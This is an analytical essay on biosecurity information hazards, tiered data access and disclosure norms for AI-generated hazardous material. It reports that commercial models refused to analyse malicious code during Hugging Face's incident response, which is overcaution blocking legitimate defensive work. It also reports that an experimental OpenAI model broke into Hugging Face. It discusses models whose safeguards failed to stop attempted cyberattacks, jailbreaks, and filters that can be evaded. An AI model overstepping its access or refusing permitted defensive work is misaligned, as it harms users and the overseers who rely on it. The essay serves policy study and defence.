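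In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks.

Other estimates of the gap are similar but less informative about biology. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best American models overall (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). In August the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*,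 2026).

The same is true of the two institutes' joint report on Kimi K3, an even larger open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests. The assessment did not cover biology. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Few people own computers that could run it, but an organisation could rent them.

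Filtering training data is the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model is downloaded, but makers of leading models have disclosed little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported a staged release for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in September.

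These gaps limit how long restrictions on hosted models can be useful. If open models are also four to eight months behind in biology, one of them will match Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, between October 2026 and February 2027. From then on, Anthropic's filter on that model would mainly hinder people who did not know about the open model. The delay still has some value if health agencies and companies that make DNA use the time to improve their defences.

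Supporters of open models say that holding back American ones would not help. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that people elsewhere could obtain similar abilities. He also objected to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Open models can also help defenders. When an experimental OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models. They refused to examine some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

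Stoica's first point is strong when a comparable model is already public. It is much weaker for the first model to reach a new level of danger, because releasing that model would give everyone an ability they didn't have before.

### Five levels of biological data

A developer can leave hazardous data out of a model, but nothing makes other developers do the same. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers from several universities warned in 2026 that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments. Some researchers therefore want to control the most dangerous data before it reaches developers.

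*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a system of Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). A dataset's level depends on what an AI model could learn from it. The name echoes laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | Kind of data | Condition for access | Examples of security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
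| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits and alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Also physical security keys and hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for the particular use | Also a secure research environment |
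| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | Screening in advance | Also facial recognition and closer tracking of the data |

In a secure research environment, scientists send their code to the data instead of downloading it. They can take away only results that pass a check. For the most hazardous data, the host would also bar them from exporting the weights of models trained there. Health researchers in England already use such a system, OpenSAFELY, to study patients' records, though not to train large AI models.

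Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the classifications. The rules would bind private companies as well as researchers with government grants.

The rules would apply only to new data, so the restrictions at BDL-1 would leave much similar data that is already published unrestricted. The rules could do more at the higher levels, where the important data comes from experiments linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, which an attacker could not easily repeat.

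The design is based on the assumption that a model needs such experimental data to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will function. If future models can also learn the most worrying abilities from sequences, the strictest controls would protect the wrong data and the proposal would need revising. Partly for this reason, they want researchers to test how much each kind of data adds to a model's abilities.

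### The case for open data

Bloomfield and colleagues accept most of the case for openness. Open data speeds up discovery, helps scientists work together and lets them check one another's results. But they argue that these benefits do not justify publishing everything, and that a narrow set of rules would leave nearly all biological data open.

They also argue that controls on data could make it easier to publish models, because a developer has less reason to withhold the weights if attackers cannot get the data they would need for hostile fine-tuning. This would help scientists who care more about using a model than about seeing all its training data, but it works only if the withheld data is hard to find elsewhere.

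Outbreaks are a difficult case because scientists need to share data quickly. The proposal would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That is probably the right choice, since delay could lead to deaths, but the data would stay public after the outbreak ended, and an attacker could later use it as easily as a vaccine developer.

Scientists also worry about slow or unfair decisions. The US National Institutes of Health has run committees that control access to human genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months to decide. Some scientists have found the decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. The new system would therefore set fixed deadlines and let scientists appeal to a neutral body. OpenAI's terms for its biology programme do not offer such an appeal. Congress would pay for a shared secure environment so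 that small laboratories could afford to comply, though they might still have to pay to use it.

Academic incentives are another obstacle. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees says that it took years to persuade such committees to value open-source software, and that most of them would still not give similar credit for a tool released under managed access. The same problem could discourage young scientists from producing restricted data, unless universities and funders reward that work.

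Some biological data is becoming less open anyway, for commercial reasons. NTI (2026) expects the gap between open and proprietary datasets to widen as companies collect their own data to train better models. A company's private dataset may be well protected, but the company alone decides who can use it. Under the BDL proposal, public rules would govern new pathogen data whether a university or a company produced it.

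Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that other countries would have to adopt similar rules. If even one country with advanced laboratories let its scientists publish BDL-4 data, developers everywhere could train on it.

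## Releasing research that contains hazardous generated material

Researchers who study the misuse of generative models sometimes produce hazardous material, and then have to decide what to publish. They want to warn people about the danger, and other scientists need enough detail to check their claims, but the same detail could help an attacker.

### Toxic molecules from a drug company

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse drug discovery AI. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, decided to find out by using the company's own software to look for toxic molecules.

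In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line. They did not narrow the list or test any of the molecules.

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government institute that hosted the conference, and the 2021 attendees were among the first outsiders to learn of the result. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors then outlined the experiment in a commentary, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2022. They withheld the new molecules and the details of their approach, although the journal's reviewers could see those details.

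Ekins recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the text before the team submitted it. The team had already censored itself, but the editor and reviewers cut more. Publication took five months and then happened by accident, before anyone had told the team.

Withholding the list probably protected the public less than it might seem. Readers of the commentary learned that the idea had worked and that similar software was readily available, so a skilled person could try to repeat the experiment. Having to regenerate the list is an obstacle, but not a large one if the original took a company less than a day of computing.

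Experts disagreed about how dangerous the molecules were. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software on this evidence. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up a weapons programme. The experiment could not settle the question because nobody tested the molecules, and testing them would have meant making suspected nerve agents.

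The paper got the attention of governments. The researchers briefed the White House science office, and Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He has since asked whether publication "should have even happened". The team suggested that developers could control access to such software through waiting lists and APIs, but the published accounts describe no way for other scientists to apply for the 40,000 molecules.

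### Warning the DNA companies before the public

In late 2023, Microsoft researchers were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. In computer tests, they found that protein design tools could generate versions of toxins, including ricin, that DNA companies' screening software failed to flag. Publishing the flaw immediately could have helped someone exploit it.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the researchers borrowed a practice from computer security. People who find a "zero-day", an unfixed flaw, often tell the software's maker privately and publish only after a fix is available. A small group at the workshop agreed that the screening flaw was this kind of problem. The researchers then worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to study the flaw and develop fixes. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* names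 contributors from Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, which make DNA, and from the screening company Aclid.

Microsoft and Twist published a report on the pilot project in 2024, and the full study appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. Microsoft says it delayed disclosure until the fixes were widely adopted.

According to the *Science* paper, the updated tools detected, on average, about 97% of the redesigned sequences judged most likely to work like the originals. Because they missed about 3%, Microsoft had reason to keep some details private even after the update. The update also did nothing about suppliers that don't screen their orders.

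These figures measure how well the software recognises designs, not how many of the designs would be dangerous. As with the drug company's molecules, nobody could responsibly make the proteins to find out. James Diggans of Twist told a workshop that this made it very difficult to determine when a result posed a real threat (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025).

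Diggans also described how hard it was to agree on what the pilot report could include. Reviewers' opinions varied widely and tended to reflect their tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had outsized influence because the authors could end up removing information until everyone was satisfied. If each of ten reviewers had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a detail, it would have only about a 35% chance of staying in the report. A process like this can remove a lot of information that most reviewers would have published.

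Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale said that the outside reviewers of its ESM3 model reached agreement fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones. ESM3's reviewers were also judging a general tool, while Microsoft's were judging a description of a specific weakness. Diggans wanted formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard, so that the decision would depend less on who reviewed the work.

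### How scientists can get Microsoft's data

Other scientists need Microsoft's data to check the results and improve the screening tools. Microsoft therefore gave the data to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from science.

IBBIS divides the data and code into tiers by potential hazard, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, much as under NTI's tiers for biological design tools. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement, written for the tier or project, that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

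IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the storage and reviews indefinitely, which avoids the staffing problems that university groups face with managed access.

Another advantage is that IBBIS is independent, whereas Microsoft sells AI tools and might have been reluctant to share its data with a competitor or a critic. However, Microsoft does not say how long a decision takes or whether a rejected applicant can appeal, so scientists may still face some of the same problems they have with AI companies' own access programmes.

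*Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. The endorsement matters because authors who restrict their data can have trouble publishing, as happened to the US national laboratory that restricted its epidemic model.

A group of screening specialists now wants to make private warnings routine. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe a consortium, founded in 2024, that maintains a shared definition of which sequences are dangerous and coordinates the response to weaknesses in screening tools. They point out that a weakness in one tool tends to appear in others, often because the tools rely on the same public data or the same understanding of biology. Warning a single company about a flaw therefore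 isn't enough to protect the public, and publishing a flaw in one product may expose all of them.

### Virus genomes designed with human viruses left out

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the nonprofit Arc Institute posted a preprint (a paper not yet peer reviewed) about using AI to design complete virus genomes. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. *Science* published the study on 6 August 2026, and many news reports treated it as new.

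The researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to generate thousands of candidate genomes based on a well-studied phage. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that they built 285 of the designs and that 16 of those, about 6%, produced working phages. Some killed *E. coli* better than the natural phage in direct competition. A mixture of the new phages also killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one, which is the main medical reason for the work.

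In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote, who has an academic background in phages, thinks the reports exaggerated how new the viruses were. Eukaryote compares the model to one that has read many copies of a famous poem and writes a slightly altered version. If that is right, the study is weaker evidence that AI can design unfamiliar viruses. Eukaryote still wants scientists to stop this line of research before it gets further.

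The main safeguard was excluding human viruses from the Evo models' training data. Drug Target Review reports that the researchers recommend such exclusions and expert oversight throughout the design process, and that they think existing safety frameworks could be adapted to cover the work.

Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote a commentary published alongside the study in *Science*. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* quotes them as calling the exclusion "commendable" but warning that fine-tuning could partly undo it, and saying that nobody yet knows how easily or how far. They also asked for laws requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic genetic material.

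The researchers published their method and results, and the Evo models they started from were already free to download. Neither Kovac nor Xinhua mentions any part of the study that readers must request access to. Open publication is easier to defend here than it would have been for Microsoft's data, because the phages are harmless to people and may become useful drugs. The method is harder to judge because a scientist could apply it to another virus. The safeguard that makes this difficult is in the model rather than the paper.

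### A weakness that everyone has to fix

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They describe the weaknesses as mathematical and say there is no immediate threat to the public.

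The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The government went public before they did, when the National Security Agency advised on 2 December an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings rattled the markets before the companies and the government coordinated their statements.

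Nobody can repair a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics the way a company can usually repair a software bug, so people have to stop using the algorithm. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards agency, so the companies could tell everyone what to switch to without identifying what was broken. They plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

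This partial disclosure gives defenders enough information to act but not to check the claim. An independent cryptographer cannot tell from the announcement how serious the weaknesses are, whether they would be practical to exploit, or whether "not an immediate threat" is too optimistic. The companies have restricted access to the findings and announced no way for outside researchers to apply for it, whereas Microsoft's critics can ask IBBIS for the data.

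The methods may not stay secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI note that laboratories outside the United States also do this research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately. If a third group can do the same, withholding the methods gives defenders some time to switch but does not remove the danger. The companies are also strengthening their models' safeguards so that other people can't use the models to develop new attacks.

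### Why some releases were more orderly than others

| Case | What the AI produced | Who heard first | What the researchers published | What they withheld | Who can get the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug company, 2022 | 40,000 molecules predicted to be toxic | Spiez Laboratory and its conference | A commentary describing the experiment in outline | The new molecules and details of the approach | No application process described |
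| Microsoft, 2025 | Redesigned toxins that screening tools missed | A small workshop group, then DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers | The flaw, the fix and the overall results | Hazardous data and code | Applicants approved by IBBIS, by tier |
| Phage genomes, 2025–26 | Genomes of viruses that infect bacteria | No private warning reported | The method and results | Nothing, as far as news reports mention | Not applicable |
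| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | The US government | That the weaknesses exist, and which standards are unaffected | The algorithms, methods and exact dates | No application process announced |

Microsoft's release was the most orderly, largely because the people who could fix the problem were few and easy to identify. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group for DNA companies that screen their orders, has more than 40 members. Microsoft worked through some of the best-connected members. The companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since none would want to fill a dangerous order.

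A small group can also keep a secret for longer. Suppose each organisation has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking in any month. Ten organisations would have about a 61% chance of keeping a secret for ten months, but 40 would have about 13%. A private warning therefore works much better if a few organisations can develop the fix and distribute it without explaining exactly what it is for.

Anthropic and OpenAI could not have waited for a fix in the same way. Banks, hospitals, governments and ordinary software companies all have to replace the affected cryptography, and the two AI companies could hardly have asked them all privately. They had to announce the problem while most systems were still vulnerable, which made it more important to withhold the methods.

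Urbina and his colleagues at the drug company had nobody to warn who could solve the problem. A DNA company can update its screening software, but no update makes a toxic molecule safe. Governments could control the ingredients or ask developers to restrict similar software, but these measures take years and do not depend on which molecules are on the list. The researchers could have delayed publication and still never had a fix, so they had to choose between saying nothing and publishing a warning with the most dangerous parts removed.

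An orderly release also needs a custodian for the material researchers withhold. Microsoft could pay IBBIS to do this indefinitely, but a university laboratory or a small drug company probably couldn't afford to. Without a custodian, researchers have to choose between publishing hazardous data and keeping it from everyone, including people working on defences. Jamie Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that government funders would have to help pay for managed access.

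Journals can help only if authors come to them before making the work public. By the time *Science* published the phage study, the preprint had been available for about 11 months, so the editors could not have withheld anything in it. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the same workshop that many developers of biological AI tools do not care about formal publication and post their models and results online.

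Ekins now advises researchers to weigh the benefits and risks before they begin, and to ask whether they should do the work at all. NTI's Bio Funders Compact, launched in 2024, encourages funders to review biosecurity before they award money, when a scientist can still change the design of a project and has no hazardous results to withhold. But a company that pays for its own research, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, would face such a review only if it chose to set one up.

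## Where the usual reasons for disclosure fail

Researchers deciding what to publish can draw on practices from two older fields. Scientists usually publish in full so that others can check and build on their work. Computer security researchers usually warn the software maker before publishing. Both practices developed around things people had written or discovered, and some of the reasoning behind them works badly for material a model can produce on request.

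### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by what spreads. A data hazard is a specific piece of data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person can develop without being given the details. Proof that something is possible can be enough to create one, because others then know that the effort may succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea among the many that are already public.

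The last kind exists because an attacker has many ways to do harm and must search for a good one. Experts who publicly agree on the most dangerous possibility do some of the attacker's searching. Attempts at secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

By this scheme, the drug company that generated 40,000 toxic molecules withheld the data but published the idea, and the news coverage added attention.

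Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, since the benefits of knowledge may far outweigh the harm. He noted that when a response is needed, people can do less of a certain kind of research instead of suppressing the results.

### The influenza papers of 2011–12

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, although that figure leaves out anyone who never saw a doctor. It did not spread easily between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as substitutes for people. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

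The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. All 23 members voted in December 2011 to recommend that the journals remove key details and share them only with researchers who needed them (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the likely benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring did not justify the security risk. The board had no legal power over the journals, but the journals and the researchers agreed.

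Fouchier wanted full publication. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he argued that countries with infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for so they could stamp out a dangerous outbreak early. He also thought terrorists had much easier options.

In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind in March. It voted unanimously to support publishing one paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025).

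The board reversed its position partly because it had come to think the work less dangerous than it first seemed, and partly because selective sharing was impractical. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international way to get the details to the people who needed them and that no agency would take on the job. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that full publication was the safest choice. IBBIS now handles this kind of sharing for Microsoft's protein data, so a board facing a similar dispute today might have that option.

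### When secrecy and openness backfire

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that a simple choice between openness and secrecy overlooks much of the problem, because both can backfire. They compare the flu dispute with two other cases.

In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared the paper could help someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another team might otherwise create something similar by accident. Some experts later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs.

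The second case began in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacteria, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins, a mistake that the secrecy had kept hidden.

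Lewis and colleagues would judge such cases by their worst possible outcomes. They thought the toxin might at worst become a terrorist weapon, which favoured at least limited disclosure. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so they would demand a much better reason to publish.

The value of disclosure also depends on who the likely attackers are. If only a few sophisticated groups pose a threat, they probably know the easy discoveries already, so publishing those discoveries mostly helps defenders. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery on their own, and publishing it could help them.

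### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) developed a fuller way to make this comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders, and also whether an effective defence exists and how much it would cost to spread.

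By this test, the case for disclosing software flaws is strong, because a company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. The case is weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems building by building. The case is weaker still for knowledge of uranium enrichment, which helps someone make a bomb but is useless for designing a better shelter.

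Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their examples were mostly fake text and voices, which are hard to "patch" because they exploit ordinary trust between people. They deliberately left out the other benefits of science, so a paper could make misuse worse and still be worth publishing.

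The warning about borrowing rules from another field also applies to generated biology. Five common rules each depend on a condition that a generative model can remove.

### "It is already public"

A textbook is the same for every reader. The reader has to find it, understand it and work out which parts apply. People who say a model's answer is harmless because the facts are public assume that the user still has to do this work.

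*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) notes that GPT-4 could supply accurate information in risky fields that was public but hard to find, and raises the possibility that later models will offer original insights.

A model that adds no new facts can still help an attacker by selecting the relevant sources. If a project depends on combining 4 particular papers out of 50, there are 230,300 possible sets of 4. All 50 papers may be free to read, but the right set is not written down anywhere. Bostrom's attention hazard involves experts making such a choice in public. Extending it to a model that makes the choice privately for one user is an inference, but the attacker avoids the same search in both cases.

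A model can also explain a paper in simpler terms and adapt its methods to the user's equipment. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, this should let more people apply a discovery they could not have made themselves. That too is an inference, and the uplift trials support it better for written work than for laboratory work.

The rule still holds for a single fact that an ordinary search returns immediately. Refusing to explain how manufacturers grow flu vaccine, for example, protects nobody. The rule also holds fairly well for specialists who know the literature, although a model may help them with a neighbouring field. In both cases the model saves the user little work, which is a better reason to answer than the information being public somewhere.

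### "Review it before release"

The flu board had two manuscripts, named authors and several months. This kind of review requires a limited amount of material and a chance to stop it from spreading. Even when the material is limited, review may come too late. Holtcamp observes that once scientists have written a manuscript, controlling its spread around the world is virtually impossible.

Human review can handle ordinary research. Holtcamp describes a survey in which investigators screened 3,444 progress summaries from projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health and flagged 2.9%, or about 100, as possibly dual-use. If a chatbot gave a million answers about biology a day and reviewers flagged the same share, they would have 29,000 answers to examine each day.

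A model's answers also have no author who submits them and no publication date. A user can ask for a design, save it and never show it to anyone. Classifiers screen these exchanges, but they have to work almost instantly and usually with little information about the user. Developers can test the model before releasing it, but only on a sample of what people might ask.

Official reviews have a different gap, in that they leave out private research. After the flu dispute, the US government began to review risky research before funding it. Its 2012 policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect. Epstein points out that the 2024 version still applies only to government-funded research, and that extending it to private research would take new regulations or a new law. A company's model and a private user's request to it would therefore usually be outside these rules.

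Review before release still works when somebody has collected generated material into a fixed set. A journal can examine a paper about designed genomes, and a developer can examine a dataset or model weights before publishing them. Another chance for review comes when a user wants to turn a design into DNA. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis the natural place for a safeguard. A company that makes DNA sees only the designs people try to order, far fewer than models generate. That advantage would shrink if more laboratories made their own DNA with benchtop machines.

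### "Tell defenders so they can fix it"

In computer security, a person who finds a flaw often gives the software's maker a deadline to fix it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may disclose a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the maker, whether or not a fix exists. The deadline gives slow companies a reason to act, provided they are able to fix the flaw.

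In *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, Millett (2024) doubts that disclosure deadlines suit weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. Some may be impossible to fix, and others may need far more time. Other biological defences can take even longer to develop, whatever the deadline. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, for which scientists still had no vaccine after decades of work.

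A generative model makes the mismatch worse, a point none of these writers considers. A software maker can repair flaws one by one because each repair is quick. If a model can propose thousands of hazardous designs and each would need its own treatment, a list of them gives defenders more problems but no defence. They would gain more from a method that works against a whole class of designs, and they might need only a few examples to develop it.

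Warning defenders before publishing worked for Microsoft because DNA companies could update their software. It should also work for most jailbreaks of a hosted model, since the developer can update the filter for everyone. But if the same jailbreak works on a downloaded model, publishing it after the hosted service is fixed would still expose everyone to misuse of the downloaded one. The usual deadline doesn't help in this case, so the researcher might have to report the weakness without publishing the method.

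Some defences take years but are still worth starting. The mousepox paper encouraged work on drugs, and the flu papers showed health agencies what to monitor. A public warning is useful in such cases if the defenders did not already know about the danger, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that it adds little if they did.

### "Withholding contains it"

Restricting access to an output keeps it secret only while other people would find it hard to produce the same thing. Generated material may be easy to reproduce from the start. Anyone with the model can run it again, and the separate cryptography findings at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that a rival model may give a similar result.

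Removing something from a model's training data does not always keep it from users either. Chan and colleagues describe tests in which ESM3 could often reconstruct known hazardous proteins, even though its developers had removed safety-relevant sequences from the data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general AI systems may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out of other tools.

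This weakens the case for secrecy, but people can infer too much from it. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish the argument that an attacker could generate the material anyway from the argument that another company will release it anyway. The first bears on how much publication would help an attacker. They would exclude the second from the decision, because every researcher could use it to excuse a release that nobody wants the whole field to make. They suggest asking what decision one would want everyone in the field to take.

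Withholding also does not need to stop every attacker to be useful. It still hinders those who lack the skill to run the software or have not thought of the idea. Lewis and colleagues' point about unsophisticated attackers applies here, although general AI agents may reduce the need for skill by running the software for them.

Secrecy remains most useful for laboratory results, which are much harder to reproduce than a list of generated sequences. This difference suggests that a research group with both a long list of generated designs and measurements showing which ones work should worry more about releasing the measurements.

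### "The finder knows what was found"

Someone who reports a software flaw can usually demonstrate it on a test computer. Most disclosure rules are written for a finder who has done something similar and can tell others how serious the problem is.

The botulinum case shows that this can fail even when scientists have the toxin itself, and with a generated design they may have only a prediction. Chan and colleagues note that novelty alone does not make a sequence dangerous, since a pathogen also needs traits such as the ability to multiply in its host and spread. They found no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and then confirmed in a laboratory that it worked.

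Testing the design, the obvious remedy, may create the hazard. Millett advises people who find a weakness in DNA screening to take as few steps as possible towards making a physical agent. Making even part of a dangerous agent could be a crime, whatever the motive, and a successful demonstration could make the information more hazardous.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 designs and only 10 would work. An attacker who steals the list still has to find those 10. But if a well-meaning researcher has tested all the designs to find out how serious the risk is, an attacker who steals the results gets the most valuable information, the 10 working designs, without having to do the tests.

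Speakers at the National Academies workshop disagreed about what to do. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said that avoiding laboratory tests makes it harder to predict what new proteins will do, and suggested running risky experiments under strict controls in government facilities. Another participant thought some work should stop, because experts who see a 50% chance that a design is worse than the most dangerous existing viruses do not need an experiment to decide against the design.

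The second view is more convincing in extreme cases, because a 50% chance of catastrophe is reason enough. It gives little guidance when experts' estimates range from one in a thousand to one in ten. Such wide disagreement may be more common for designs unlike anything in nature. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it. They also say that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable, but for generated pathogens, seeking that information can conflict with being cautious.

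Finders can still know what they have when they can test it safely. The phage researchers, for example, could safely grow their viruses. Programmers can run suspicious code on an isolated computer, and mathematicians can check a proof. Finders may also know without a test when a model repeats information about a pathogen whose dangers scientists established long ago.

### Publishing evidence about safeguards

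Details that would let outsiders check a developer's filter can also help an attacker avoid it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how knowledge of a defence can become knowledge of an attack. One of their examples is Grover, a model built to write and detect fake news. When its developers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. The developers could improve the detector, but only by training it on many of those articles.

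Studies of misuse have the same problem. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their finding is an attention hazard, because people with little training can learn from it that a model could help them. They published overall results without operational detail, reasoning that defenders needed early evidence that lack of expertise was becoming a weaker barrier to misuse.

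That is a reasonable compromise for a study whose main result is a comparison between groups. It is harder to defend when outsiders want to question the details. If a developer reports that a filter catches 99% of hazardous requests, a critic will ask which requests the developer tested and who judged them hazardous. Publishing the 1% that got through would answer the critic but also help an attacker. Publishing only the rate reveals much less, so the danger of disclosing particular failures is a poor reason for withholding the rate.

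Cryptography may allow some checks without disclosure. Chan and colleagues describe SecureDNA, a system that compares a customer's DNA order with a database of hazardous sequences without revealing either to the other party. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a particular private model got a stated score on a test, while keeping the model's weights and training data secret.

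Such a proof would stop a developer from inventing the score or secretly testing a different model, though it would need a great deal of computing for large biological models. It could not show that the model lacked dangerous abilities or that the test was any good. Chan and colleagues report that simple features of a sequence, such as its length, can be enough to solve some biological benchmarks. Finding that kind of flaw takes an independent expert who can see the questions, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

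### The case for openness

Supporters of openness can accept that all five rules sometimes fail and still distrust secrecy, because it gives power to the people who decide what is secret. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that people inside a culture of secrecy use "access to deeper secrets" to gain status. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would make a country stronger even in purely military terms.

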